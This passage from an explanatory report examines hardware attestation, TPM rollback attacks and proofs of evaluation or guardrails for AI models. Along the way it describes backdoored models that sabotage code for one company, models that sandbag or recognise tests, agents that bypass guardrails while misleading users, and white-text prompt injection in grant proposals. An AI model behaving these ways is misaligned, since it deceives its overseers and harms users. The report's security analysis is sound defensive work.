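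EVOLVE's restriction to the CPU is a bigger obstacle than size. Its monitor cannot track what a GPU writes to the GPU's own memory. NVIDIA's drivers also need an operating system kernel, while EVOLVE's programs run directly on the VM's firmware without one. The paper leaves both problems to future work, along with language models.

EVOLVE's formal verification covers only the monitor's basic checks, such as whether an address falls within a given section. EVOLVE forbids writes to the input, the monitor or its record, and writes to the output by unauthorised code. It does not forbid writes to the model's own parameters, so the weights still depend on other protections. EVOLVE could complement a check like Gan and Ghodsi's, which would establish that the right model was loaded, while EVOLVE would establish that this model produced the answer.

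### Saved state that an attacker can turn back

All of these methods assume that the hardware works as its maker intended. In November 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin showed that the TPMs in some PCs did not.

BitLocker's PIN can be short because the TPM counts wrong guesses and slows down anyone who makes too many. Many PCs now have a firmware TPM, which runs inside the main processor but stores its state, including that count, on a separate flash chip. The processor encrypts and authenticates the state, so someone who opens the case cannot read or forge it. An old copy is still genuine, though, and if the PC accepts one, the count returns to its earlier value.

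Some newer PCs have counters in the flash chip that are supposed only to go up, so that the machine can detect when old state has been restored. In *Hello Again*, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) found that AMD's firmware did not check whether a counter had increased. Chips from Winbond, a leading flash manufacturer, could leak the secret key that authenticates the counter's value. Two AMD desktops without such counters accepted an old copy. The Intel machines they tested detected a plain restoration of old state, but an Intel laptop with a Winbond chip was vulnerable through the leaked key.

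By default, the TPM allows 32 wrong guesses, then one more every ten minutes. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs takes about 19 years. On the Intel laptop, Werling and colleagues could make about 34 guesses per minute, enough to try every PIN in 20 days.

| Digits in the BitLocker PIN | Longest search with the lockout working | Longest search after a rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 4, if an administrator allows it | 69 days | 5 hours |
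| 6, the default minimum | 19 years | 20 days |
| 8 | 1,903 years | 6 years |

The rollback figures are calculated from a measured rate. In the test, the researchers found a PIN they had set themselves after 236 guesses, in just under seven minutes. The attack requires physical access and custom equipment, so a casual thief is unlikely to use it, but Microsoft recommends a PIN specifically for owners who worry about a skilled attacker with time to open the case. The boot measurements don't reveal the attack, because the laptop runs its genuine boot manager throughout.

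The flaws have different remedies. AMD confirmed the problem in its firmware on 17 November and plans fixes for most of the affected chips by February 2027, according to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026). Winbond told the researchers it was evaluating the issue and might revise its chips, but gave no date. Ferreira concluded in *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (2026) that PCs with Winbond flash cannot be fixed without new hardware. Werling and colleagues are slightly more hopeful because they think an Intel firmware update could return these PCs to an older form of rollback protection.

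Microsoft rated the researchers' report on Windows Hello, its sign-in system, as moderate severity, below its threshold for an immediate fix. It agreed to raise the recommended minimum Hello PIN from four digits to six. The researchers reported the BitLocker attack separately and suggest raising the minimum PIN length from six digits to eight. Longer PINs don't fix the flaw, but owners can adopt them immediately, and each extra digit makes searching for the PIN take ten times as long.

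Encryption and authentication show that saved state is genuine, but not that it is the latest. Old boot managers with valid signatures pose the same problem. The usual defence is a counter that only increases. The Berlin findings show that the counter must be kept where the attacker cannot tamper with it, and that the processor must confirm each increase. Firmware TPMs had moved the TPM's work inside the processor, away from exposed connections on the motherboard, but putting the counters in the flash chip exposed part of that work again.

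A service that releases the keys to AI models has state of this kind too. Suppose its administrators remove a flawed loader from the approved list on Tuesday, and on Wednesday someone restores the service from Monday's backup. The backup is authentic but contains the old list, so the flawed loader can obtain the weights again. Restoring a backup could also roll back a limit on key releases or a log of past releases. This could happen without an attacker, since restoring a backup is an ordinary response to a failure.

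Strict protection against rollback can make repairs harder. The flash chip in one of the researchers' laptops failed during their work. They could not replace the chip alone because the processor would accept only the secret key it shared with the original, and the manufacturer said they would have to replace the whole main board.

An attacker could exploit another TPM flaw without opening the case. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* says the flaw could let a local attacker with elevated privileges falsify the keys that sign a TPM's reports. Someone with those privileges on a laptop has usually taken over the machine already, but an AI server's operator normally has them and may be the party whose honesty the customer wants to check. AMD's list of affected products includes EPYC server processors.

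AMD published the bulletin on 11 August 2026, according to Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Safety Vulnerabilities* (2026). TechSpot reported that updates had been available for months by then, but server owners still have to install them. A verifier that accepts TPM reports therefore needs a list of safe firmware versions, and it should not rely only on a version number signed with a key that the flaw could have let someone falsify.

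### Physical access to an AI server

Researchers have also found ways to undermine TEEs with physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a report from academic researchers that someone with physical access could potentially run their own code on the AMD Security Processor. Chantasantitam and colleagues identify that processor as the root of trust for attestation in SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential VMs, so an attacker who controlled it might be able to falsify reports. In October 2025, a separate group of academics announced TEE.fail, an attack in which physical access to a server could expose keys that sign attestation reports for Intel's confidential VMs.

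AMD says the attack on its Security Processor falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but in December 2025 it released firmware to make the attack harder on several series of server processors. NVIDIA excludes all physical attacks from its threat model, even the basic ones that the Confidential Computing Consortium expects a TEE to resist.

A vendor can reasonably limit what it promises, since no chip can withstand every laboratory attack. But calling an attack "out of scope" doesn't mean it is difficult. The exclusion also means that the vendor doesn't promise to stop such attacks by the operator of an AI server, one of the parties that attestation is supposed to guard against.

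A successful physical attack on server attestation can also do more damage than one on BitLocker. Defeating the TPM in one laptop exposes the contents of one disk, but someone who extracts an attestation key from one server could sign reports with any measurements they liked, and use them to request model keys or to reassure customers anywhere. The attacker could take the key from a second-hand server bought for the purpose instead of the one that runs the model. The false reports would pass until the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked the key.

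A second factor would limit this. A key-release service could accept reports only from machines whose hardware identities the model's owner had recorded in advance, much as BitLocker can require a PIN as well as the right boot measurements. An attestation key from a second-hand server would then be useless. The owner could also require an employee to approve each release. Neither measure would stop an operator who extracted the attestation key from a machine on the list, and most customers cannot compile such a list themselves.

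Guards, cameras and locked cages make it harder for outsiders and lone employees to reach the machines. They help a model's owner who runs the data centre or trusts the company that does. If the operator itself is under suspicion, someone independent has to guard the machines, or at least inspect and seal them. The customer then has to trust that person, which is the kind of reliance on other people that attestation was meant to reduce.

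Newer hardware could remove some of the weaknesses. Many current server processors encrypt a confidential VM's memory but cannot always detect when someone replaces a block of it with an older encrypted copy. Intel's first TEEs could detect this, using a hash tree with counters, but only for a small region of memory. Protecting hundreds of gigabytes this way would take up extra memory and reduce speed. It would also require new processors, and operators keep servers for years.

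## Why an unmodified model is not thereby a safe one

Even with flawless hardware, attestation shows only which files a server is running. A customer who wants to rely on the server's answers has to accept four premises:

1. The evidence is genuine: real hardware signed it, recently, for this server.
2. The measurement equals the reference value.
3. The reference value belongs to a known artefact, such as a program with published source code or a model that somebody has examined.
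4. That artefact behaves acceptably.

Attestation supports premises 1 and 2. The signature, certificates and nonce are evidence that the report is genuine, and comparing two hashes shows whether they match. The customer cannot learn from either check what the hash stands for.

Published builds and weights help with premise 3, because outsiders can reproduce the file and compare hashes. Castes points out in *On Attestation Dilution* that in practice many hashes in an attestation belong to closed firmware that users can neither identify nor audit. He proposes measuring dilution by counting them, so a report with ten hashes, of which the user can verify seven, has a dilution of three. The count is easy to understand, but it treats all hashes alike. A server with entirely open software and secret weights would have a dilution of just one, even though that hash covers the file that most affects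 the answers.

Premise 4 needs evidence from outside attestation. For a small program, people can get much of it by reading the code. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built an attested relay that carries messages between AI agents and model providers. They warn that "attestation proves code identity, not benignity", and they kept the trusted path to 851 lines so that customers could check it. In a small trial, they planted ten violations of the relay's security rules. One ordinary coding agent found eight of them, and another found all ten.

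Nobody can audit 400 billion parameters by reading them. Evidence about a model's behaviour comes mostly from tests, which cover only a sample of the situations in which it will be used.

### Three cases in which the hashes match

Suppose a vendor signs a boot manager, and researchers later find a flaw that lets an attacker take it over. In the toy example, this is the old boot manager that brings the register to 11. The program already had the flaw when it was released, even though 11 was the correct value. A TPM that released a key when the register held 11 worked as designed. The hash keeps matching until a verifier removes 11 from its list.

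Suppose a model learns during training to insert faults into code written for one particular company. An auditor who hasn't noticed this hashes the finished file and gets 60, so a server that correctly loads the file reports 2. The matching value shows that the server loaded the same file the auditor hashed, with the harmful behaviour still in it. Developers screen training data partly to prevent such outcomes, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

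In the last case the model is sound, but the operator changes its system prompt to play down a drug's side effects. The weights still have a digest of 60 and the register still holds 2. If the loader also measures the prompt, the check can detect the change. A reviewed prompt with a digest of 9 would bring the register to 7 × 2 + 9 = 23, and an altered one with a digest of 10 would bring it to 24. Hashing more files would not have helped with the flawed boot manager or the badly trained model.

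| Case | Genuine evidence? | Matches the reference value? | Known artefact? | Acceptable behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed boot manager with a flaw | Yes | Yes, until the verifier removes it | Yes | Not if an attacker exploits the flaw |
| Model that learned harmful behaviour before anyone hashed it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor has the file | No |
| Sound model with an altered system prompt | Yes | Yes for the weights; no if the policy also covers the prompt | The weights are, the prompt isn't | Not under this prompt |

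### Attesting a property instead of a file

Sadeghi and Stüble's 2004 paper, *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms: Caring about properties, not mechanisms*, criticised the Trusted Computing Group's attestation and sealing functions for relying on exact hashes. In the general scheme for attesting properties, a trusted authority lists the configurations that have a given property, such as keeping different users' files apart, and the verifier checks that the machine has one of them. Many different programs can then qualify, but the verifier still relies on the authority's judgement that each configuration has the property.

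A TEE can itself measure some properties of a machine-learning model by running an evaluation and signing a statement that contains the hash of the weights, the hash of the test and the score. Suppose the hash of the weights is 60, the hash of the test is 17, and the model gets 88 questions right out of 100. The TEE signs 60, 17 and 88. A customer whose server attests to a weights hash of 60 can apply the score to that server without seeing the weights. If the server reports 61, the customer has no score for it.

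A zero-knowledge proof, which shows by mathematics alone that a computation was correct, could do the same without trust in a hardware maker, but the method is still very slow. In their paper on EVOLVE, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite overheads of 518 to 4,200 times the training time for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a chatbot.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a provider that won't share its weights and an auditor that will share its test only with a regulator. It works as follows:

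1. If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the audit, another TEE makes a quantised copy and signs the hashes of both versions.
2. The provider and the auditor each verify the audit TEE. The provider then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements. It publishes one overall result and a signed statement in a public log.
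4. A TEE that will serve the model downloads the statement, hashes the weights that the provider loads, and shuts down if the hash is wrong.
5. With each answer, the serving TEE returns a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for the provider to cheat, for instance by training the model on the questions.

The prototype ran a four-bit, eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for cloud machines. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered exam questions (MMLU), summaries of news articles, and requests that might draw a toxic answer (ToxicChat).

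| | TEE | Ordinary machine, same number of CPU cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the paper's prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The introduction's figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary CPU machine with the GPU. The TEE would need 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, while the GPU needs about eight minutes. Most of the gap comes from running the model on a CPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with TEE features to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

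According to the description, the signed statement binds the audit to its result, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. A real implementation would have to sign the result too, or someone could attach a false result to a genuine statement.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit the quantised copy and deploy the full model, using the signed hashes to convince others that the audit is a valid approximation. The hashes show where the copy came from, but not that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, the four-bit and 16-bit versions scored 7.5 percentage points apart on the exam questions, although a difference in context size explains some of the gap.

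### A later system that uses a GPU

*PAL\*M*, the January 2026 system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, runs on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100. To produce what they call a proof of evaluation, the TEE signs the hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score, together with the GPU's attestation.

They ran MMLU on three language models of about four to eight billion parameters. Hashing and attestation took 0.9 to 2.5 percent of the running time when the test data was in protected memory, and 7.7 to 11.2 percent when it stayed on disk. The baseline was already a confidential VM, so these figures leave out any slowdown from the TEE itself. They still suggest the earlier prototype's enormous overhead came from its hardware, not from the approach itself.

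Measuring data on disk adds more overhead because *PAL\*M* hashes it record by record, and many programs read records in random order. An extend-style hash would give a different result for every order, so *PAL\*M* multiplies the records' hashes together. In a toy version, records with digests of 3, 5 and 7 give 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which leaves 4 after dividing by 101, whatever the order. Each hash also covers the record's position in the file, so a host that supplies the wrong record for a position changes the result.

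Verifiers can join such statements into a chain. One might show that a TEE fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset, a second might give the tuned model's test score, and a third might link that model to an answer. Linking a single answer is slow because the system hashes the whole model. For the largest of the three models, linking raised the time from 14.5 seconds to 43.3. Over a session of 50 prompts, the increase was proportionally much smaller, from 227 seconds to 256.

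### What an attested score leaves unproved

An attested score is only as informative as the test. A high MMLU score is evidence that a model can answer exam questions, but very weak evidence about whether it would sabotage code. Keeping the test secret prevents cheating, but it also keeps most people from criticising the test, so the customer also has to trust the auditor and the regulator to have chosen a good one.

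The 2.4 percent toxicity rate in the Schnabl prototype comes from 12 toxic answers out of 500. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate is about 1.4 to 4.1 percent. A signed attestation protects the count of 12 from tampering but doesn't narrow that interval.

The score also depends on the test conditions. For ToxicChat, Schnabl and colleagues used a short system prompt telling the model to be a helpful assistant. A deployed model may have pages of instructions and access to tools. *PAL\*M* lists the inputs to an evaluation as the model, the tokenizer and the test data, so a verifier has to look for the system prompt or the sampling settings in the measured program. The party that requests the evaluation also receives the evidence and passes it on, so a provider in that position could try several settings and hand over only the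 best result.

Some models deliberately underperform in evaluations, which Schnabl and colleagues mention as a reason for better audits. A TEE can stop people from interfering with a test, but it can't stop the model from recognising the test and behaving differently. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that evaluations like Petri, its automated tool for probing models' behaviour, "are only proxies for real-world misalignment". Attestation would make the reported result of such an evaluation more trustworthy, but the evaluation would still be a proxy.

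### Proof that a guardrail ran

Some developers give an AI agent a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's inputs, answers or actions and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. Users of a remote agent normally can't tell whether the advertised guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting an open-source guardrail in the measured part of a TEE. The developer then loads the agent, including its system prompt, as a secret that the TEE does not measure. The hardware signs the measurement together with a hash of the answer and, optionally, the question.

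The researchers altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer in 210 trials, and verification caught every change. Checks and answers took 25 to 38 percent longer than on an ordinary server. The machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the ordinary server.

According to Jin and colleagues, users should trust such a proof to show that the named guardrail ran when the agent produced the answer. Users should not take it as proof of safety, and developers should not advertise it as such. One reason is that guardrails make mistakes. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 percent of unsafe messages, and 41 percent of the messages it flagged were safe.

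The guardrail's code also has to be public, so a malicious developer can study it for ways past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users with false advice. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a bug in the measured program to bypass the guardrail altogether. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text, such as prompts, and no executable code. They also advise users to ask for guardrails that researchers have tested widely, since most people can't judge one from its source code.

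The prototype sends messages to Llama Guard, the model that judges them, through an outside service, so the measurement covers the code that makes the request but not Llama Guard's weights. In the chat version, the signed document includes the answer but not the question, so someone could pass off a genuine answer as the reply to a different question.

The proof is still useful despite these limits. A developer who skips the guardrail to save money can no longer claim to run it, and skipping it may well be more common than deliberately attacking it.

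### What identity evidence is good for

Behavioural evidence has the opposite weakness, because a test result helps a customer only if the server runs the model the testers examined. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in simulated scenarios where it acted as a research assistant at an AI company, but customers use the released version. If the tested and served weights had the same hash, the results would carry over directly, at least under similar prompts and tools. Otherwise, someone would have to argue that the changes since the snapshot did not matter.

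Identity evidence also exposes a silent substitution, whether the provider is dishonest or careless. Schnabl and colleagues note that their system would catch accidental mix-ups of audit results or deployment of the wrong version. They also suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use it in court after a crash to show that the model in control had passed the audit. If someone later finds a fault in a model, a record of hashes identifies which past answers came from it.

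Judging every case with the same model sometimes matters more than using the best model available. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers a public agency that uses a language model to help a human panel score funding proposals. The agency keeps the model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. In the proposed design, a TEE signs a bundle for each application. The bundle records the model, rubric and prompt template used, the scores, and hashes of both the submitted file and the cleaned-up text that the model read.

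Suppose 1,000 people apply, and after 600 evaluations somebody replaces the model with a harsher one. The last 400 applicants are at a disadvantage even if the new model is the better judge. An auditor can find the switch by comparing the bundles, without seeing either model. The agency signs and publishes its approved hashes when it adopts the policy, so it can't later change what counted as approved. An applicant who suspects that someone shortened their proposal before scoring can have the auditor check both text hashes.

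Applicants may tamper too, for example by hiding instructions to the model in white text. The design removes such content and records what it finds, but the paper concedes that no set of cleaning rules will catch every trick. If a hidden instruction raised an applicant's score, the attestation for that score would still be valid.

The paper also acknowledges that a poorly trained model will produce "attestable but poor evaluations". If the model gives lower scores to applicants from little-known universities, it may do so in every bundle. But an auditor who knows that one model produced all the scores can measure the bias more easily, and the agency will know which decisions to reopen. It also matters who keeps the list of approved hashes, because an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper therefore favors giving the job to a regulator or another independent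 body.
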